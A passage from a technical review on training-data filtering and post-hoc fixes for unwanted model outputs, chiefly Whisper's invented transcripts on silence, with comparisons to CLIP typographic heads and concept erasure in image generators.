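The same can happen with images. Some filters remove every caption that isn't in English, and a CLIP model trained mostly on English captions will probably give a correct Bengali caption a low score. *No Filter* (2024) is about cultural and socioeconomic diversity in such models. This diversity suffers if filters remove pictures with non-English captions or from poorer regions. A model might then recognize a kitchen in Ohio but not one in rural Bangladesh. A high ImageNet score would not rule this out, and tuning a filter to ImageNet may even make it worse.

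Filters that judge captions by their style carry a related risk. *Trust the Model* (2025) used a small model that processes images and text to select captions from a web dataset. The selected captions fitted their images better and were easier for language models to predict, but the paper warns that filtering too much may reduce variety. Predictability is therefore an ambiguous sign of quality, because captions become easier to predict when they are clear but also when they all sound alike.

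### Replacing labels instead of removing pairs

A recording or picture with a bad label can still be useful if it is relabeled. Koluguri and colleagues used Whisper to re-transcribe most of their audio, even where subtitles existed. They first used a voice detector to limit transcription to parts with speech, which reduced both invented text and transcripts that broke off early. An existing dataset, MOSEL, contained Whisper transcripts of many of the same parliamentary recordings, and one of them left out the closing words "our debate is closed".

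A recognizer trained on 14,000 hours of the new English transcripts did about as well as one trained on 23,500 hours from MOSEL. Its average word error rate on a set of English tests was 12.57%, compared with 12.68% for the MOSEL recognizer. On FLEURS, with punctuation and capitals ignored, the rates were 13.93% and 15.77%. This comparison can't show how much the filters contributed, because the Granary pipeline also changed how Whisper transcribed the audio.

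Rewriting can be even more effective for images. In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), a model that processes images and text wrote new image descriptions that were on average four times as long as the original captions. A CLIP model trained on about 150 million of the resulting image-text pairs scored 52.5% on COCO and 77.9% on Flickr, two common retrieval tests. A model trained on 2 billion pairs selected by DFN scored 51.9% and 77.3%. The HQ-CLIP model did slightly better with less than a tenth as many pairs, although writing the descriptions takes a lot of computation.

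Detailed, fluent captions should help most on tests like retrieval, so this result may not carry over to other tasks. The reported CLIP scores are also higher for the new captions, but they are weaker evidence because generic words can easily raise them.

The main drawback of rewriting is that it replaces the varied habits of many people with those of one model. A model that learns to write captions from datasets such as PixelProse will probably adopt their stock openings. The rewriting model can also repeat the same kinds of factual errors. If it usually miscounts animals in a herd, it will do so in thousands of captions, and a filter based on a similar model is unlikely to catch the errors.

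The experiments with edited captions for LLaVA-7B showed that correct details can cause hallucinations if the trained model can't detect them in the image. A caption four times as long contains more such details, so it can also cause more hallucinations.

*Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (Poncelet and Van hamme, 2025) presents a way to keep imperfect labels without treating them as accurate. The labels are Flemish television subtitles, which shorten sentences, correct grammar and turn dialect into standard Dutch. Training a speech recognizer on these subtitles as if they were exact transcripts made it worse at transcribing speech.

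Poncelet and Van hamme therefore treated exact transcripts and subtitles as two different languages. In their most efficient design, a shared part of the model processes the audio. One text generator then produces an exact transcript, and a second produces a subtitle after a further processing step. Subtitles train the shared part and the subtitle generator, but not the transcript generator. The model improved at both tasks without filtering or realignment of the subtitles.

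This approach might also limit the damage from subtitle credits, because unspoken lines would mainly affect the subtitle output, but Poncelet and Van hamme did not test that. The approach works only if developers know which labels are subtitles, and web data often doesn't include that information.

### Whether filters remove the unwanted output

Most of these experiments measure average accuracy. DataComp reports recognition and retrieval scores, and the speech experiments report error rates on recordings of people talking. These scores don't measure how often a model outputs a credit for silence or reads a note instead of recognizing an apple. In the invented speech test described earlier, a model that added a credit to every silent segment had a word error rate of only 0.14%. A filter could therefore remove the cause of this behavior and hardly change the score, and a large improvement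 in the score could come from a filter that didn't affect the behavior at all.

Researchers have measured the effect directly for some other filters. Models trained on deduplicated text copied far fewer long passages, and toxicity filters lowered the toxicity of a model's output. For speech, the clearest case is the filter on YODAS data that stopped a small recognizer from repeating itself. The repetition was visible only because it pushed the error rate above 100%.

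*Distil-Whisper* directly measures invented text on four collections of long recordings. Whisper large-v2 repeated five-word sequences 23,792 times, and the smaller model did so 18,503 times. Words that nobody had spoken amounted to 3.3% of the reference transcripts' word count for Whisper large-v2 and 2.1% for the smaller model. The paper concludes that the smaller model hallucinates less.

The filter may have contributed to this, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The smaller model also has only 2 layers in the part that generates text, compared with 32 in Whisper, and it was trained on curated speech collections instead of raw web audio. The developers trained versions with seven filter thresholds, which would have been ideal for measuring the filter's effect on invented text, but they report only word error rates for these versions. The type of model also has a large effect.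 An older CTC recognizer produced only 7,971 repeated sequences, even though its word error rate was more than twice as high.

All of those recordings contained speech, and on silence the smaller model may be no better than the original. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a set of speech tests focused on African accents, lists error scores on silent audio of 43.3 for a later version of Distil-Whisper and 41.9 for Whisper large-v3. These scores fit Zolkepli's argument that filtering Whisper's transcripts doesn't stop the next model from inventing text. They are only weak support, because the smaller model also reuses the part of Whisper that processes audio, which could explain the similarity.

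A direct test would compare recognizers that differ only in the filter applied to their training data, using recordings on which invented text is easy to count. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) comes close to this design. The researchers added mismatched labels to 360 hours of audiobook recordings to produce recognizers that hallucinate easily, then compared how often they hallucinated before and after adding noise to the test audio. Someone could extend this experiment by filtering out the mismatched labels and repeating the count, once with scattered label errors and once with a stock phrase paired with silence.

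Developers can also add training examples that show the correct output for the kind of input a model gets wrong. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) did this for the first version of Canary, described in *Less is More*, by including 300 hours of noise, music and other sounds without speech in the second stage of training. They found that this significantly reduced invented text but didn't eliminate it.

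These 300 hours were only 0.4% of the audio for speech recognition, but Puvvada and colleagues treated them as a separate language and sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its hours. Sounds without speech would then make up about 3.5% of the recognition examples, nine times their share of the audio. The developer of the invented corpus mistakenly did the opposite and discarded most of the blank segments. Sampling more sounds without speech can work even if some credits have slipped through every filter.

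## Correcting a trained model

OpenAI has not released Whisper's original training data, so only OpenAI could retrain the model on a cleaner version of it. Other researchers have tried to correct the finished model by removing silence from the audio before the model processes it, deleting stock phrases from its transcripts, training it a little further, and changing its internal activations while it runs. Many of these corrections work, but some cause transcripts to omit a good deal of real speech, and most don't remove the model's learned link between silence and stock phrases.

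### Speech detectors and phrase lists

A speech detector can limit Whisper to the parts of a recording with speech, as in the Granary pipeline. Another program can then delete loops and known stock phrases from the transcript. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested both methods on short recordings that Whisper could transcribe without errors. They added up to 30 seconds of other sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. These are the results when the added sound did not overlap the speech:

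| Correction | Transcripts with a loop or listed phrase | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and deletion together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Only a fifth of the untreated transcripts contained a loop or a listed phrase, yet there were more errors than spoken words overall, so some of the loops must have been very long. The 0.0% for deletion was guaranteed, because the researchers counted invented text with the same list they used to delete it. The error rate of 17.1% is more informative because it includes invented text that the list missed, real words that it deleted, and ordinary mistakes caused by the added sound.

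Filtering transcripts with a phrase list can delete real speech because the filter uses only the text. If a presenter ends a video with "thanks for watching", the correct transcript contains the same words as an invented one. Barański and colleagues therefore listed only phrases that Whisper had invented more than four times and that are improbable in ordinary English. They also matched each suspected phrase to the audio and looked for speech sounds that were improbable or had an odd length.

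Because of this caution, the list leaves out "Thank you", the most common invention, along with "so", "the" and eight other frequent outputs that are too ordinary to include. Together they make up 39% of the text that Whisper invented in the researchers' recordings without speech. The problem can be worse with other sounds. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of short city noises, Wang and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 output "so" for 55% of the clips. Maryam Abbasihafshejani and Murtuza Jadliwala built a similar phrase list for *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, and on the same collection it lowered the share of clips with invented text only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

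Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only on audio already known to be blank, because about a fifth of the transcripts of real speech in his collection also exactly matched a listed phrase. But once a clip is known to be blank, a system can discard the whole transcript without using the list.

Speech detectors are better, but their accuracy also depends on the sound. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero recognized only 61% of environmental sounds as non-speech, far below its performance in the table.

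Changing how Whisper searches for its output can increase unwanted text. When Barański and colleagues raised the beam size from 1 to 5, the share of transcripts with a loop stayed at about 15%, but the share with a listed phrase rose from about 5% to 15%. A larger beam also produced more copied sentences in translation. Some software for running models also lacks settings of this kind. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, which many companies use, offers neither Whisper's check for silence nor its test for repetition.

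### Attention heads that contribute to invented text

Wang and colleagues looked for a correction inside Whisper large-v3. Each of the 32 layers in its text generator has 20 self-attention heads, which work only on the text written so far. The researchers switched off one head position at a time across all layers and counted how many UrbanSound8K clips the model still produced any output for. Switching off positions 1, 6 and 11 had the largest effect. They then tried several changes to the model and also measured its word error rate on the two LibriSpeech test sets, one of clear recordings and one of harder ones.

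| Change to the text generator | Clips with output | Errors, clear speech | Errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three head positions switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three head positions fine-tuned | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Everything fine-tuned | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's summary is that 3 of 20 heads account for over 75% of the invented text. Each of the three is a position repeated in every layer, so together they are 96 of 640 heads. "Account for" is also too strong, because the effects of switching off different positions are not additive. Switching off positions 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off position 1 alone, and switching off a fourth position as well as the three increased both the invented text and the word error rate.

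Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 105 hours of noise, music and other non-speech sound with empty transcripts. When they trained only the three head positions, invented text fell by more than 80% and recognition became only slightly worse. When they trained the whole text generator on the same data, the resulting model was useless, with an error rate of 100%, the same as a recognizer that never writes anything.

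LibriSpeech's audiobooks don't include speakers thanking viewers for watching, so the test can't show whether the corrected model still transcribes a stock phrase like that when someone actually says it.

### Training on stock phrases that people really say

Zolkepli measured this problem on a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech sounds. The Malay model produced words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But when synthetic voices spoke the stock phrases, it recovered 41.1% of them, while large-v3 recovered 69.8%.

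He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs with different settings. Both runs in a pair used silence, music and noise with empty transcripts, and some ordinary speech. One run also used 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice speaking a stock phrase, with the phrase included in the transcript. In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding these clips reduced invented text on real recordings without speech, and in 32 it improved the recovery of spoken phrases.

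A model trained mostly on blank clips can lower its loss by making text less probable whatever the audio contains. If the same stock phrase is spoken in some clips and must not be invented on others, the model has to use the audio to fit both. This is a good explanation of the improvement, but the added clips also lowered the share of blank examples from 77% to 47%, which may account for some of it. Adding the same number of clips of other speech instead would show how much of the improvement depends on the stock phrases.

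In the run that Zolkepli considers best, the rate of invented words fell to 2.4% on silence, or one clip in 42, and from 99.9% to 47.8% on real recordings without speech. Recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. The word error rate on English speech from LibriSpeech rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. That average rose in every other run too, so a developer who tested only English would have missed the main drawback.

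### Projecting away from invented text

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method intervenes while Whisper is running and needs no further training. They collected non-speech clips on which Whisper invented text and others on which it correctly output nothing. At a chosen layer of the text generator, they paired internal states from the two groups and subtracted one from the other in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that captured most of these differences.

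A state h is a list of numbers, and the rows of a matrix B are the r directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The correction replaces h with:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The product hBᵀ measures how far the state extends along each direction. Multiplying by B turns these lengths back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. With α = 1, nothing remains along those directions. For example, if h = (3, 2) and the only direction is (1, 0), then hBᵀ = 3 and the new state is (0, 2). The projection is low-rank because r is small. For large-v3, the researchers removed 4 directions out of 1,280 in one late layer.

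The projection mainly raises the probability of Whisper's "no speech" marker, so that Whisper's ordinary check discards the text. In tests on three sizes of Whisper and three collections of non-speech sounds, always applying the projection reduced the share of clips with invented text from an average of 31.31% to 2.44%. In a gated version, Whisper first processes the clip normally, and the projection applies only if the marker's probability reaches a low threshold (5% for large-v3). This version reduced the average to 3.74%.

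The check also discarded more real speech. Large-v3 lost almost none of the LibriSpeech recordings without the projection, but lost 10.5% of the clear recordings and 11.5% of the harder ones when the projection was always on. The gated version lost 2.9% and 1.4%. For the medium-sized Whisper model, even the gated version lost 10% of the harder recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that a service could mark doubtful passages for review instead of deleting them.

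A separate speech detector still looks like the better choice where one is available. In the researchers' own comparison on large-v3, the WhisperX detector left invented text on 5.24% of clips, compared with 4.09% for the gated projection, but it lost no real speech.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also compare their 2.74% on UrbanSound8K with the 15.51% that Wang and colleagues measured for the fine-tuned heads, but they counted only text that remained after Whisper's check for silence, while Wang and colleagues counted any output. The uncorrected model scored 76.08% by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method and 99.97% by Wang and colleagues'.

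### What the location of a correction shows

Even if changing a few heads or directions stops most invented text, the link between silence and stock phrases may not be stored there, because corrections work in several different places. Zolkepli got better results when he trained Whisper's feed-forward layers, which process each position of the text separately, as well as its attention heads. When the data included the spoken phrases, this was better at all 15 settings he compared.

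*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes another correction, applied in the part of Whisper that processes audio, before any text is generated. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Shifting 10 features in each of two layers cut the share of non-speech clips that got past large-v3's check for silence from 86.88% to 27.33%. But it also raised the character error rate on one Chinese test from 9.3% to 59.9%, partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

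Whisper also represents the difference between speech and other sound while it is inventing text. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) trained a simple classifier on the text generator's internal states. In most of the layers, the classifier perfectly separated speech from non-speech clips chosen because Whisper transcribed them as words. The task may have been easy, since the speech and the other sounds came from different collections. But if Whisper does represent the difference, a small change that makes its output depend on it more strongly could be enough to stop the invented text, wherever the stock phrases are stored.

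Loops seem to be more localized. In the same study, replacing the output of one of the 640 heads that connect the text to the audio stopped 78% of loops. However, switching off a part can stop a behavior that only passes through it, so the loops may originate elsewhere.

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) gives a more direct reason for caution. It studied two methods that look for the parameters responsible for a memorized training image in the image generator Stable Diffusion and set them to zero. The researchers found many different inputs that made the model produce the same image. For one of the methods, the parameters selected for two such inputs overlapped by less than 60% in most layers, about as much as those selected for two different images. The method had found parameters that mattered for producing the image from one input, but many other inputs also produced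 it.

The location is even weaker evidence about the origin of the behavior. The projection directions separate clips on which Whisper writes text from clips on which it doesn't. Such directions could exist whether the credits come from a learned link with silence or from a fallback on common text.

The wording of an unwanted output is better evidence of its source than the layer that produced it. When Glazer and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio's text generator partly processed versions of the audio signal, it produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. They tentatively traced the sentence to the RAVDESS speech collection by its wording.

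### Erased or suppressed

A correction erases an association if the model no longer contains it, and suppresses it if the model still contains it but something keeps it out of the output. Speech detectors, phrase lists and other decoding rules, including minimum Bayes risk decoding in translation, can only suppress an association because they don't change the model. The same is true of projection, feature steering and switching off heads. When these methods are removed, the original behavior returns. The add-on that reduced subtitles in LTX-2.3 can also be removed.

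Suppressing a behavior may be what a developer wants when the behavior comes from a useful ability, as CLIP's habit of relying on written words does. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reduced this habit by blocking what certain attention heads, at most about a tenth of the total, add to the vector that summarizes the image. Accuracy on pictures with misleading words rose by up to 22 percentage points on one test, and accuracy on the unaltered pictures fell by less than one point. Adjusting these heads' attention to the picture could also make the model more or less sensitive to writing, so the ability was clearly still there.

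*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such heads without labeled examples, by looking for those that respond to pictures with little in common except their printed words. Suppressing these heads improved results on misleading pictures by up to 46.9% but reduced general accuracy by up to 1%. Another version applies the correction only when a head responds unusually strongly, much like the gated projection for Whisper.

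Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could erase an association, but if an output disappears, that doesn't prove the association is gone. The parameter-removal methods for Stable Diffusion also make permanent changes. Before the correction, the model reproduced 98% of a set of memorized images from their captions. One method lowered this to 20% and the other to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues then searched for other inputs that would produce the images, by adjusting the numbers that represent the caption in 50 small steps. With these inputs, the corrected models reproduced 99% and 72% of the images, respectively.

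A long enough search could force a model to produce almost any picture, so the researchers ran the same search on images the model had not memorized. It reproduced none of them, and the researchers estimate that an arbitrary image would take more than 500 steps. The corrected models must therefore still have contained the memorized images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. They repeatedly searched for inputs that still triggered a memorized image and trained the model to produce a similar but different picture instead. Afterwards, their search recovered only 2% of the memorized images, and the model's general image quality had not declined. Training a small add-on the same way failed. The full fine-tuning result is the best evidence of erasure among these corrections, but the final test used the same kind of search as the training,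 and a different search might recover more.

Other tests look for traces of the removed information without searching for new inputs. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore supposedly removed information from the internal states of image classifiers, and largely succeeded for most of 12 removal methods. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes a test in which the original image generator runs the first 5 of 50 steps and the corrected one finishes the picture. With one removal method, Van Gogh's style came back.

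Brief retraining is another way to test whether a correction removed what a model learned. Liu and Zhang (2025) used it in *Erased or Dormant?* to show serious weaknesses in two methods for removing concepts from image generators. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that removal methods for language models can create neurons that hide knowledge instead of deleting it, so the knowledge easily returns with further training. The test is convincing only if a model that never learned the material needs clearly more training to produce it than the corrected model does.

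For Whisper, the aim is to remove the link between the stock phrases and audio without speech. Erasing the phrases themselves would be a mistake, because people do say "thanks for watching". Choosing examples for removing the link is difficult. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the training texts that support an unwanted output are usually unknown, and that the choice of texts affects both what a model forgets and what else it loses. Zolkepli avoided this problem by creating new examples from Whisper's outputs.

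No one has tested whether the unwanted behavior was erased from his fine-tuned models, from those of Wang and colleagues, or from the Whisper model that was briefly trained to stop guessing speaker names. One could train a corrected Whisper model a little further on ordinary speech, with no silent clips and no credits, and then play it silence again. If the credits came back, the link between silence and credits must have survived the correction. If they didn't, one could then train the model on a few silent clips labeled with credits and compare how quickly it learns them with how quickly a recognizer that has never been trained on any does.
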